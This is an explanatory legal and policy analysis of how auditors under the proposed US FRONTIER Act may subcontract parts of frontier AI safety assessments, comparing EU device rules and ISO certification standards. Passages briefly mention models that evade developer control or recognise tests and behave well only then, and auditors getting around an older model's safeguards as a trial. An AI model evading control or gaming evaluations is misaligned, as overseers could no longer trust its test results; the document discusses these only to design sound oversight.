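# Subcontracting in third-party AI safety assessments: what passes to the subcontractor and what stays with the auditor

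## The firms, the rules and what the bill says about subcontracting

A third-party AI safety assessment is an outside organization's review of how well an AI developer controls the most serious dangers of its models. Bills now before the US Congress would require such reviews for the largest developers, and Illinois has already enacted a lighter form of audit. Few audit firms employ every kind of expert the work needs, so a firm that takes on an assessment may want to subcontract parts of it to specialists. Someone must then decide which duties pass to the subcontractor and which stay with the firm that signs the report.

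One detailed answer is in section 5(d) of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9925) whose full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It is not law. Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte, so any statement about the bill has to specify the version.

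### Who hires whom

Four parties take part in a subcontracted assessment. The developer is the company whose models and safety practices are under review. The retaining auditor is the firm the developer hires. Under the July bill, it must be an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses for this work. The subcontractor is a separate organization that does part of the assessment for the retaining auditor. The licensing authority grants the auditor its licence. Under the July bill, this is a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

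The developer hires the IVO, and the IVO hires the subcontractor. The developer and the subcontractor do not need a contract with each other. The Under Secretary has no contract with any of them and acts through licensing. An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that names the subcontractors it proposes to use and describes their technical qualifications. Once licensed, the IVO must send each assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

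This arrangement leaves a gap because a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. A subcontractor that promises the IVO to keep the developer's secrets has made no promise to the developer or the government. Commercial lawyers usually narrow the gap with a flow-down clause, a contract term that makes a subcontractor accept duties from the main contract. A legislature can go further, as Section 5(d) does, by creating a pass-through obligation, a duty of the retaining auditor that the law also places directly on the subcontractor.

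### Compliance audits and assessments

The July bill provides for two kinds of outside review, but its subcontracting clause covers only one. Both start from the developer's "frontier AI framework", a document setting out how the company measures and reduces catastrophic risk. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own framework. An assessment evaluates whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and mitigation are good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, draws the same distinction in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, describing the IVO's task as judging whether a framework is adequate when the developer follows it properly.

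A framework might commit the developer to test each new model for dangerous biological knowledge with a set of multiple-choice questions. The developer passes the compliance audit on that point if it ran the questions and recorded the scores. An assessor would also ask whether multiple-choice questions reveal what a malicious user could get out of the model over a month of conversation, and might conclude that they do not. A careful generalist with access to the records could do the audit, but the assessment requires someone who knows the biology.

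| | Compliance audit | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the July bill | Section 4(c) | Section 5 |
| Which developers need one | "Large": over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | "Very large": over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
| Who performs it | A competent third party, with no licence | A licensed IVO |
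| What it settles | Whether the developer substantially complied with its framework | Whether the developer's measures achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Outside expertise | The auditor needs experience of employing or contracting with technical experts | The IVO may subcontract portions to specialist organizations |

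A very large developer needs both reviews, because section 6 of the bill adds the duties of each tier to those of the tiers below. The top tier includes roughly five companies, according to the online commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

After each assessment, the developer must file a summary of the findings, which must include the IVO's view of whether the developer conformed to its own framework. An IVO therefore does some compliance work, although the bill's definition of "assessment" mentions only adequacy.

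### Why one firm rarely covers the whole field

The need for specialists follows from the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

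Each of these risks requires assessors with different expertise. To judge the biological risk, an assessor has to know the published literature, because the definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. Assessing the cyberattack risk requires people who break into computer systems professionally. Assessing a model's ability to evade control requires machine learning researchers, who have to design tests that a capable model will not recognize as tests and behave well in for that reason.

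A framework must also cover the protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Protecting them is defensive security work. Section 5(b) includes the developer's "governance policies and practices" in the assessment. Reviewing these is closer to corporate auditing and involves checking who has the authority to stop a release, whether bad test results reach that person, and what happened the last time they did.

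The specialists' findings then have to be combined into one overall verdict. Under the July bill, mitigation is acceptable when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A virologist can report how much a model helps with a pathogen, but somebody else has to weigh that against the model's likely benefits.

The sponsors don't seem to have expected the government to have all this knowledge in-house either. Under section 3(c), the Under Secretary must set up procedures for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise on granting and revoking licences.

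Employing full-time specialists in every field would be expensive for a single firm, though a large consultancy might try. With about five compulsory clients in the country, the firm would have very few engagements to cover their salaries, while a biosecurity laboratory or a penetration-testing company has other customers. Hiring a specialist organization for one engagement is also a cheaper way to keep methods current than rebuilding a department. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and under the July bill an IVO whose methods become obsolete must lose its licence. Whether enough qualified organizations exist is less certain. Section 7 would require the Comptroller General to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others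 out.

### Section 5(d), paragraph by paragraph

Section 5(d) has three paragraphs. Paragraph (1) allows an IVO to subcontract "one or more portions of an assessment" to "an organization with specialized expertise", provided that the IVO remains fully responsible for the assessment, any resulting report and its other regulatory obligations under the Act.

The clause requires the subcontractor to be an organization, so it does not obviously cover an individual consultant who joins the IVO's own team. The organization must also have specialized expertise, which suggests that an IVO may not use the clause just to add staff for routine work. However, the bill does not define "specialized expertise", and a firm short of staff could probably describe most of its needs that way.

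"Portions" is even vaguer. Paragraph (1) doesn't cap the number of portions or their share of the work, so an IVO might argue that it can subcontract the whole assessment, portion by portion, to different specialists. But the bill defines "assessment" as a review "conducted by an IVO", and a firm that only collected other people's results would have trouble showing that it had conducted the review. An express limit would have been firmer than this inference from the bill's structure.

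The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, differs slightly from the bill's text. Under the summary, IVOs may "subcontract specialized portions of an assessment while remaining fully responsible", but in the bill "specialized" describes the organization that receives the work, not the work itself. The bill's wording would therefore let an IVO send an ordinary document review to a specialist laboratory, which the summary's wording would not. Only the bill's wording would have legal force, although a court might consult the summary for what the sponsors meant.

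Under paragraph (2), a subcontractor that performs any portion of an assessment must "stand in the place of the retaining IVO" and comply with every obligation that section 5 and the licensing regulations under section 3(c) place on the IVO "with respect to the work the subcontractor performs". The paragraph lists requirements on technical qualifications of personnel, conflicts of interest, and confidentiality, but the word "including" means that the list is not exhaustive.

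The subcontractor's obligations depend on the phrase about its own work. A laboratory that tests a model's knowledge of pathogens would have to meet the conflict-of-interest rules for that testing but would not have to produce a six-monthly report on the whole company. The obligations also depend on rules about conflicts of interest, funding and licensing, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write. Until those rules were written, a laboratory could not know exactly what it was agreeing to.

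The pass-through in paragraph (2) applies only to subcontractors that perform a portion of an assessment. An applicant's licence plan, however, must list any subcontractors that will help it carry out its responsibilities under the Act, which could include a company that only stores its files. That company might hold the same secrets as the laboratory but have duties only under its contract.

The phrase "stand in the place of" is the hardest in the section to interpret. Lawyers often use such language for substitution, as when an insurer pays a claim and then takes the policyholder's place to pursue whoever caused the loss. Paragraphs (1) and (3) rule out a full substitution here, because the IVO stays responsible throughout, but they do not settle whether the subcontractor acquires the IVO's rights along with its duties. Section 5(e) requires a developer to give "an IVO" timely access to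 unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and section 5(q) gives an IVO immunity from certain lawsuits. A subcontractor is not an IVO, because the term covers only organizations with a licence.

The phrase can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the subcontractor stands in the IVO's place only in owing the IVO's duties, which the rest of the sentence spells out. The paragraph's heading, "Pass-through of obligations", favours this reading. On the broad reading, the subcontractor takes on the IVO's whole legal position, because Congress would have had no reason to include the phrase if it added nothing to the words that follow it. Under the narrow reading, a developer that disliked a particular laboratory could refuse to deal with it directly and insist that all material go through the IVO. The choice of reading also determines whether a subcontractor may hire its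 own subcontractor, because paragraph (1) gives that permission only to "an IVO". The narrow reading seems safer for a firm to plan around, since it assumes no right that a developer could contest.

Under paragraph (3), the retaining IVO remains "the responsible party for the assessment and the resulting assessment report", whatever it has subcontracted. Much of this repeats paragraph (1), but paragraph (3) also expressly mentions the certifications in section 5(f). These are the statements about accuracy, qualifications, conflicts and legal compliance that a senior official of the IVO, here called the signing partner, must sign. Paragraph (1) makes retained responsibility a condition of the permission to subcontract, so an IVO whose contract purported to shift responsibility to the laboratory would arguably have no such permission. Paragraph (3) instead makes the IVO responsible regardless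 of the contract's terms.

### Permission, pass-through and retained responsibility

It helps to keep the three ideas in section 5(d) apart, because a law can adopt any of them without the others.

A bill that only permitted subcontracting would let the IVO hire a laboratory and leave everything else to their contract. If the laboratory's chief scientist owned shares in the developer, the IVO might have a claim for breach of contract, but the laboratory would not have broken any public rule.

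Because the IVO retains responsibility, the government and the public have one organization to hold accountable. The IVO cannot answer a complaint about the biology chapter by blaming the laboratory that wrote it. Many subcontracting rules go little further than this and leave the main firm to supervise its subcontractor, as Article 33 of the EU AI Act does for notified bodies, the organizations that check certain products before sale.

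Pass-through places the duty on the laboratory as well. On its own, it could weaken the whole scheme, because an IVO might divide an assessment among six specialists, each answerable only for its own part, with nobody answerable for problems that no part covered. When the IVO also retains responsibility, the duties overlap. In the case of the scientist's shares, the laboratory would have broken the conflict-of-interest rules itself, and the IVO would still be responsible for an assessment that contained the laboratory's work.

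The overlap may deter some of the subcontractors an IVO would most want. Small specialist groups, such as university laboratories, may be unwilling to take on the full regulatory duties of a licensed auditor for a few weeks' work. The July bill reduces the burden by confining the duties to the subcontractor's own portion of the work, but it makes no exception for small organizations. Trahan's summary of section 5 mentions the permission to subcontract and the responsibility the IVO retains, but not the duties that pass to the subcontractor, so a laboratory that read only the summary would not learn about those duties.

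### From the June draft to the December revision

The July bill grew out of a longer proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte wrote that discussion draft, dated 2 June, with Trahan, and it also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its section 112 already included IVOs. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have had to retain an IVO for "audits and assessments", licensed by the Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* likewise puts CAISI in charge of the licensing regime.

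Between June and July the sponsors made three changes that matter for subcontracting. First, they split the June draft's single "audit and assessment", in which an IVO would check compliance and judge adequacy for every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill gives the compliance check to unlicensed auditors and keeps IVOs for the top tier, which leaves the licensed firms with the adequacy judgment, the part that most needs specialists. Second, the sponsors moved the licensing power from the CAISI Director to the new Under Secretary. Third, they added cyber weapons to the list of weapons in the definition of catastrophic risk, which widened the expertise an IVO has to find. Neither version mentions subcontractors in its definitions, but the July bill addresses them in sections 3(c) and 5(d).

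Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July. *US HB9925* (2026), from the legislative tracking service LegiScan, shows that it was referred that day to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it was still pending in September. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, section 5(d) could become law only if someone reintroduced it in a new bill.

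Trahan's revision is the most likely legislative vehicle, and it differs in substance from H.R. 9925. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan is still in talks with Obernolte, but that he has not formally signed on to the new version. The revision keeps the reliance on IVOs, a regulator in the Commerce Department and a government power to block dangerous models, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in force, whereas section 9 of the July bill would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in third-party auditing and independent verification.

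Hashim and colleagues do not discuss the licence plan in section 3(c), subcontracting in section 5(d) or the immunity in section 5(q). The revision kept IVOs, so it probably includes some rule on subcontracting, since specialists are still needed, but this is no evidence that it kept the July wording. Section 5(d) as quoted above shows what a Republican and a Democrat could agree on in July, and it should not be cited as Trahan's current proposal.

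Two rival proposals appeared in the same week of December. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues report that it too relies on IVOs to do the testing. Its auditors would face the same shortage of specialists, and the developer would have more at stake because a weak biology chapter could hold up a release. Hashim and colleagues do not say whether those auditors could subcontract. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The government would then be the one looking for outside specialists, and a clause about private auditors and their subcontractors would matter much less.

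### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, while Congress has only drafts. The law takes effect in January 2027, and developers will need audits under it from 2028. The state does not license the auditors, but it requires them to have experience "employing or contracting with" people who have the relevant technical expertise.

Section 4(c) of the July FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase, "employing or contracting with", for federal compliance audits. Under section 5(d), a licensed firm passes part of the work to another organization and the law still applies to that work, whereas under "employing or contracting with", the auditor brings in experts as employees or contractors and the only legal test is whether the auditor is competent. An Illinois auditor with no biologist on staff can qualify by having a record of hiring biologists. Because it has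 no licence, it doesn't name them in a licence application and can't lose a licence if their work is poor.

That is easier on small auditors and the experts they hire. It may be enough for a compliance audit, where the main task is to compare a company's conduct with its own document, but it would be weak support for an assessment, where a hired expert's opinion may decide the result. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary names Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the statutes targeted by section 9 of the July bill. Under Trahan's revision, by contrast, a developer could face a federal assessment and an Illinois audit in the same year, with different rules on outside help for each.

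The first auditors may start work before any of these laws applies to them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House task force that oversees it. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the deadline. Control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*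 (Stan, 2026).

Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor that employs its own biologists, security testers and governance experts, so some subcontracting under the accord seems likely. Federal law will do little to govern it. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and it cannot license an auditor or place duties directly on a subcontractor. Each company's contract with an auditor hired in December will determine whether the auditor may subcontract work, to whom, and who is responsible for the result. An auditor that wants the protections of section 5(d) will have to write them into its subcontracts as flow-down clauses, which will bind a subcontractor only to the firm that hired it.

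## Deciding which parts of an assessment to subcontract

Section 5(d) of the July bill lets an IVO subcontract "portions" of an assessment, but it doesn't list any task that the IVO must do itself. The bill is more specific about what the assessment report must contain, so an auditor can work backwards from those requirements to decide which parts to subcontract.

### From the report to a list of tasks

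Under section 5(f) of the July bill, the report must describe the scope of the assessment, the period it covers, the materials, the methods and anything that limited the IVO's work. It must also contain a detailed judgment on whether the developer's frontier AI framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation of detected risks are adequate. The IVO must list any failures or material weaknesses it found and recommend corrective actions.

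An auditor can turn these requirements into a division of labor in four steps:

1. Break each required judgment down by type of risk, so that "mitigation is adequate" becomes separate questions about biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and so on.
2. Mark the questions that the auditor's own staff lack the skill to answer.
3. For each marked question, separate the gathering of evidence from the conclusion that the report will draw.
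4. Name an employee who could find a mistake in the specialist's work. If there is nobody, hire someone before signing the subcontract.

Breaking each judgment into smaller questions should leave the auditor with less work to subcontract. For example, a biologist needs to assess whether a biology test would have detected a dangerous model, but a corporate auditor who knows no biology can assess whether a bad result reaches the person who can stop a release, since that is a governance question. An auditor that skips this step will tend to subcontract everything related to biology to a laboratory, which will then be judging the developer's management, about which it may know very little.

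Separating evidence from conclusions takes more care. Suppose a laboratory records how trained people do on a set of biological planning tasks, some with the model and some without. Those records are evidence. The laboratory can also make a finding, for instance that the model's help goes beyond what published papers offer, and the auditor needs the laboratory for this because it takes a biologist to judge. But the laboratory can't conclude that the developer's mitigation is acceptable, because that requires weighing the model's benefits against every type of catastrophic risk together, and a specialist in one type can assess only that risk.

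Gathering evidence also requires judgment. A laboratory that gives its testers two days with a model will probably find less danger than one that gives them two months, and a reader who sees only the score won't know why. The auditor should therefore approve the test plan, after taking the laboratory's advice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, is a precedent. It requires a notified body that examines a device to be able to draw up the test plan and record why it chose the measurements, even if the tests take place elsewhere.

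The fourth step also follows that regulation. Its Annex VII, which sets the requirements for notified bodies, requires them to have enough in-house competence to evaluate outside experts' work critically. For clinical evidence, a notified body must have permanent access to people with clinical expertise and employ them itself where possible. These people must recognize when a case needs a specialist, brief the specialist on the context, challenge the specialist's conclusions if necessary, and make a recommendation to the decision-maker. The equivalent for an AI auditor would be an in-house biologist who could not run the whole test program but would notice if the laboratory had tested the wrong thing.

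These steps give a workable test of what an auditor can delegate. An auditor can subcontract a task if it can specify in advance what the subcontractor must deliver and employs somebody competent to reject inadequate work. The auditor has to reach the overall conclusion itself, because nobody would be left to check a subcontractor's.

### Could an auditor subcontract everything and only sign?

The July bill could reasonably be read to permit a licensed firm to divide an entire assessment among specialists and contribute only its signature. The bill sets no limit on the number of portions a firm can subcontract, and its rule on retained responsibility makes no exception for an IVO that has subcontracted all the work. The specialists' pass-through duties would keep every part of the work regulated. The Under Secretary would also see the arrangement in the licence plan and have to find every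 element of the plan adequate before granting the licence. On this reading, the bill leaves the Under Secretary to decide how much subcontracting is too much.

The opposing argument starts from the definition of an assessment as a review that an IVO conducts, and other provisions support it. The licence plan must give the qualifications of both "the personnel the applicant proposes to use to conduct assessments" and any subcontractor, which suggests that the drafters expected applicants to have their own assessors. The signing partner must certify that the IVO was qualified to conduct the assessment. After the report, the developer has 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO then has seven days to give its own professional judgment on whether they are adequate. A firm with no technical staff could only repeat its subcontractors' answers.

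Section 5(c), which requires a licence for anyone who seeks to act as an IVO, is harder still for a sign-only firm to get around. If the firm subcontracted the overall conclusion too, the subcontractor would be doing an IVO's central job without a licence. The firm could reply that a subcontractor "stands in the place of" the IVO and is therefore covered by its licence, but that argument depends on the broad reading of the phrase and would make licensing nearly pointless.

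The case against the sign-only firm seems stronger, but it rules out only that extreme arrangement. An IVO that planned the assessment, subcontracted all the testing and reached the overall conclusion itself could plausibly claim to have conducted the review. The Under Secretary could set a tighter limit in the regulations that section 3(c) requires on minimum requirements for assessments.

### Stricter limits in device and certification rules

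EU lawmakers wrote the kind of limit that the July bill lacks. Annex VII of the European Union's device regulation, as adopted in 2017, lets a notified body subcontract only "clearly defined component parts" of its work. Outside experts may do parts of a product review or of an audit of a manufacturer's quality management system, but the notified body may not subcontract the whole of either. It must check the experts' qualifications, monitor their performance, assign their tasks and carry out the final review itself. The people with overall responsibility for the certification decision must be its own employees. Its subcontractors may not subcontract any further.

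Annex VII also bars a notified body from subcontracting audit or certification work to another audit or certification organization. A notified body short of toxicologists can hire a toxicology laboratory but can't pass the audit to a competitor. The July bill has no such rule, so one IVO could subcontract to another that has the right expertise.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that the EU AI Act sends high-risk AI in medical devices through the device regulation's own procedures. A notified body bound by Annex VII's limits could therefore assess an AI system that plans radiotherapy. The limits do not cover frontier models as such, but they show that a legislature can specify what an assessor must keep.

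International certification standards are looser. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to organizations that certify management systems, the procedures a company uses to control matters such as quality or information security. The Philippine accreditation authority, PAB, restates the standard's clauses as questions for certifiers in its *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021). A certifier may outsource part of its activities if it has an enforceable agreement with the other organization, approves and monitors that organization, and takes responsibility for the outsourced work. It may not outsource the decision to grant, refuse or withdraw a certificate. Unlike the July bill, the standard also requires that people who did not carry out the audit make this decision.

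ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for organizations that certify AI management systems. These requirements add to those of ISO/IEC 17021-1, so the ban on outsourcing certification decisions still applies. These certificates cover how a company manages its AI work, while an IVO has the harder task of judging whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

A certifier can keep the decision in-house and still have few experts of its own. European Accreditation (2019), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, advised that under ISO/IEC 17065, the related standard for certifying products, a certifier can outsource its activities, including evaluation, but not the decision. European Accreditation (2017) also accepted that the group making a decision under ISO/IEC 17021-1 could consist of external people, provided they are competent and the certifier has control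 over them. The device regulation would not allow that, because it requires the final decision-makers to be employees.

The device regulation is the better model for AI assessments. A rule that only required the auditor to make the final decision itself would permit a firm whose few employees read specialists' reports and vote on them. An IVO that chose to follow Annex VII would comply under either reading of "portions", since its own staff would have planned the work, checked the experts and reached the conclusion. It would pay more for this than a notified body does, because a notified body can spread its experts' salaries over many manufacturers, while an IVO would have about five possible clients.

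### Experts, suppliers and evaluators who are not subcontractors

The pass-through duties in the July bill apply only to a subcontractor that performs a portion of the assessment. Some people who help with an assessment are not subcontractors, so the auditor has to determine which helpers the duties cover before it drafts their contracts.

An individual expert on contract is the hardest case to classify. Section 5(d) refers to an "organization", and a retired virologist whom the IVO hires for three months is more naturally part of its personnel. ISO/IEC 17021-1 makes the same distinction. According to the PAB checklist, hiring an individual, even another organization's employee, is not outsourcing if that person has an individual contract and works under the certifier's management system. The expert must still agree in writing to the certifier's rules on confidentiality and impartiality and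 disclose any past or present ties to the company under audit. The device regulation, by contrast, applies its subcontracting conditions to both organizations and individuals. For an IVO, the distinction depends in practice on who directs the work. The IVO's own duties cover the work if the virologist follows its test plan and answers to its project leader. But if the virologist brings a team, a laboratory and a method, the IVO has probably hired an organization, even if only one person signed the contract.

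A company that rents out computing power or sells test software supplies a tool, because the IVO's staff still choose the tests, run them and interpret the output. The IVO describes these benchmarks and technologies in its licence plan as part of its own method. A supplier provides more than a tool once it starts to make judgments. Selling a set of questions with an answer key is still selling a product, but a company that tests the model on its own secret questions and returns a pass or a fail has probably performed part of the assessment, even if it bills for a software subscription.

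Developers also hire evaluators themselves. Section 4(a) of the July bill requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess the risk of crossing its danger thresholds and how well its mitigations work. That evaluator is not the IVO's subcontractor, because the developer chose it, agreed the scope and paid for the work. The IVO can treat the evaluator's report as evidence but has to decide how far to trust it. A notified body examining a device has less discretion, because it may take account of a manufacturer's test reports only if they come from competent conformity assessment bodies that are independent of the manufacturer. An IVO that reuses the developer's biology tests to save money should repeat at least some of them, so that the assessment does not rest only on evidence the developer chose.

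### Flow-down agreements or a consortium

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest proposal for dividing this work. They expect subcontracting to be common in the near to medium term because an audit needs deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, as well as specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. They propose that a lead auditor coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, assessments, conclusions and reporting. A large professional services firm could bring in specialized AI assessors through subcontracts and flow-down agreements, or the firms could form a consortium.

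Under flow-down terms, a lead auditor that has promised to keep test results on the developer's premises must get the same promise from the laboratory. In a consortium, the partners share the engagement, and each may deal with the developer directly. This could suit organizations of similar size that do not want to work under one another.

The July bill accommodates subcontracts more easily than consortia. Section 5(d) assumes that one retaining IVO is responsible for the report, and a partner that shared in the overall conclusion would arguably need its own licence. The partners could instead set up a joint company to hold the licence and work as its subcontractors, but that would still be subcontracting, with an extra company involved. A consortium would also be difficult under the device regulation, which requires the manufacturer to contract directly with the notified body for an assessment.

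Brundage and colleagues treat information security somewhat differently because it has an established market of penetration testers, who try to break into systems with the owner's permission. They accept that someone other than the lead auditor may hire the testers, but the lead auditor must then see the findings and make sure that no risk is missed between the assessments of ordinary security risks, such as the theft of trade secrets, and AI-specific risks, such as the corruption of training data.

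### Scarce skills against thin auditors

The main argument for subcontracting is that specialists are scarce and expensive. If every IVO had to employ all the specialists it needed, only a few large firms could afford a licence, and some might let generalists judge biology they didn't understand. Fathom, an advocacy group that welcomed the July bill, describes its purpose as building a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers. Subcontracting would help because a new firm could apply for a licence without employing virologists. A small laboratory could also gain experience as a subcontractor before applying for its own licence.

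Brundage and colleagues argue that a broad pool of auditors encourages variety in methods and makes a single point of failure less likely. Their support for specialists deserves slightly less weight because some of them work at organizations that could receive such subcontracts, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research. The number of auditors can also overstate the variety of methods. If four IVOs all hire the same biology laboratory, they all rely on its judgment, and a flaw in its method will affect every assessment. The annual market report in section 7 of the July bill would have to count licensed IVOs but not the specialists they hire.

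The case against subcontracting is that it may produce lead auditors with little expertise of their own. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a "front" for a subcontractor that does all the work. They see this as another reason to require lead auditors to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. But a signature helps only if the signer can tell good work from bad. Price competition makes the problem worse, because a firm with no scientists on staff can underbid one that employs several.

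Subcontracting can also make it unclear in practice who is accountable, even when one party is legally responsible. If a laboratory misses a dangerous capability, it can say that it ran the tests the auditor approved, and the auditor can say that the laboratory recommended them. Dividing an assessment also increases the risk of what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and treats the result as conclusive about the risk of the whole system or company.

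Both objections apply mainly to auditors that keep too little of the work, and a limit like the one in Annex VII would address much of them. The auditor would need at least one employee in each specialist field who could question the subcontractor. Paying these employees would make it more expensive to enter the market and might keep some firms out. The requirement still seems worthwhile, because an auditor that can't question its biologists adds little to what they could have told the developer directly.

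### An invented example: a $6 million assessment

This example and its figures are invented. A very large developer hires an IVO for six months for $6 million. The IVO employs governance auditors, machine learning researchers and a small team for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. It also has one biologist and two security engineers, who can question a specialist's work but are too few to do all of that work themselves. The IVO lists the judgments its report needs, finds that it can't answer the questions on biological weapons and cyberattacks by itself, and hires a subcontractor for each.

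| | Fee | What it delivers | What it does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology subcontractor | $0.9 million | Test records and findings on how far the model helps with biological weapons beyond public sources, and how well the developer's safeguards block that help | Whether the developer's mitigation is acceptable overall |
| Cyber subcontractor | $1.2 million | Test records and findings on the model's ability to assist or carry out cyberattacks, and on attempts to break into the systems that store the model weights | Whether the developer's security and governance are adequate as a whole |
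| Retaining auditor | $3.9 million | All other testing and review, the overall conclusion and the signed report | Nothing: it is responsible for the whole assessment |

Each subcontractor also has to state what it could not test, because the IVO must describe any limitations in the report. The cyber subcontractor costs more because it tests both the model as a possible attacker and the developer as a possible victim.

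The IVO keeps 65 percent of the fee. Its own staff review the developer's governance and risk monitoring, test whether the model can evade control, and cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. They approve both subcontractors' test plans and go through the results with them. They then weigh the model's benefits against its combined risks, identify weaknesses, recommend corrective actions and write the report, which the signing partner certifies.

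This case is an easy one under the July bill, since the IVO does most of the testing and reaches the conclusion itself. If the IVO also subcontracted the governance review and the control tests, dismissed its scientists and kept only a partner and two project managers, the report might look the same, but nobody at the IVO would be able to spot a mistake in it. The IVO's share of the fee would not reliably reveal the difference, because a firm could keep 65 percent while doing very little of the work.

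The IVO also has to look for risks that neither subcontract covers. For example, a model might help an intruder steal unpublished research on a pathogen from a university's computers. The biology subcontractor would test what the model knows and might assume that unpublished research was out of reach. The cyber subcontractor might test the model against ordinary company networks, with no reason to consider a virology department. Only the IVO sees both test plans, so it has to ask for a test that combines them.

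## Choosing a subcontractor: qualifications, independence and official approval

After deciding which tasks to subcontract, an auditor has to find a firm that can do them and that the developer can't influence. It makes sense to check competence first, because a firm that can't run the tests is unsuitable even if it is independent. The auditor may then have to tell a public authority which firm it chose.

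### Evidence that a firm can do the work

The July FRONTIER Act sets no test of competence for a subcontractor beyond "specialized expertise", although the Under Secretary could add one in the licensing regulations. Section 4(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill is a better guide. It requires compliance auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which suggests asking a firm for examples of its past work instead of a description of what it could do.

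The best evidence of a subcontractor's competence is a past evaluation together with the records behind it. A published report gives the results, but the records also show how many tests the firm ran, which ones it discarded and why. If earlier clients refuse to release the records, the auditor can set a trial, for instance by giving the firm an older model whose safeguards the auditor's own engineers already know how to get around. The trial is inexpensive, and if the firm hasn't found the weakness after a week, the auditor has good reason to doubt its ability.

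Good evidence looks different in each field:

| Field | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Studies that compare people working with and without a model; scientists who have done similar laboratory work themselves; a method for deciding whether the model's help goes beyond public sources | Scores from a written biology quiz, which show only that the firm can administer one |
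| Cyber | Reports of flaws that past clients confirmed and fixed; testers who also know how to direct AI agents | General security certificates |
| Model behavior | Past tests that found something the developer had missed; a method for noticing when a model recognizes a test | Results on public benchmarks that anyone could reproduce |

A firm's reputation may rest on two or three people who will be busy elsewhere during the assessment. The auditor should therefore get the names of the people who will do the work, check each person's record and require that no one be replaced without its consent. Section 5(d)(2) supports this, since it extends the rules on personnel qualifications to the subcontractor.

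Some work also requires government clearance or registration. US law classifies much information about nuclear weapon design, so a tester without clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is correct. A laboratory that handles certain dangerous pathogens must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, though most biology tests of AI models involve no live material. Sections 3 and 5 of the July bill don't require any clearance. The government trusts a cleared subcontractor's staff with secrets, but they may still be poor at designing tests.

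Professional certificates are less useful. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version of a bill on AI auditors, lists the Institute of Internal Auditors among the bodies that certify individuals. It also says that a number of AI auditing firms already exist, largely because of a 2021 New York City law on automated hiring tools. A firm with that background knows how to plan and document an audit, but checking hiring software for bias doesn't prepare its staff to judge a protocol for growing a virus.

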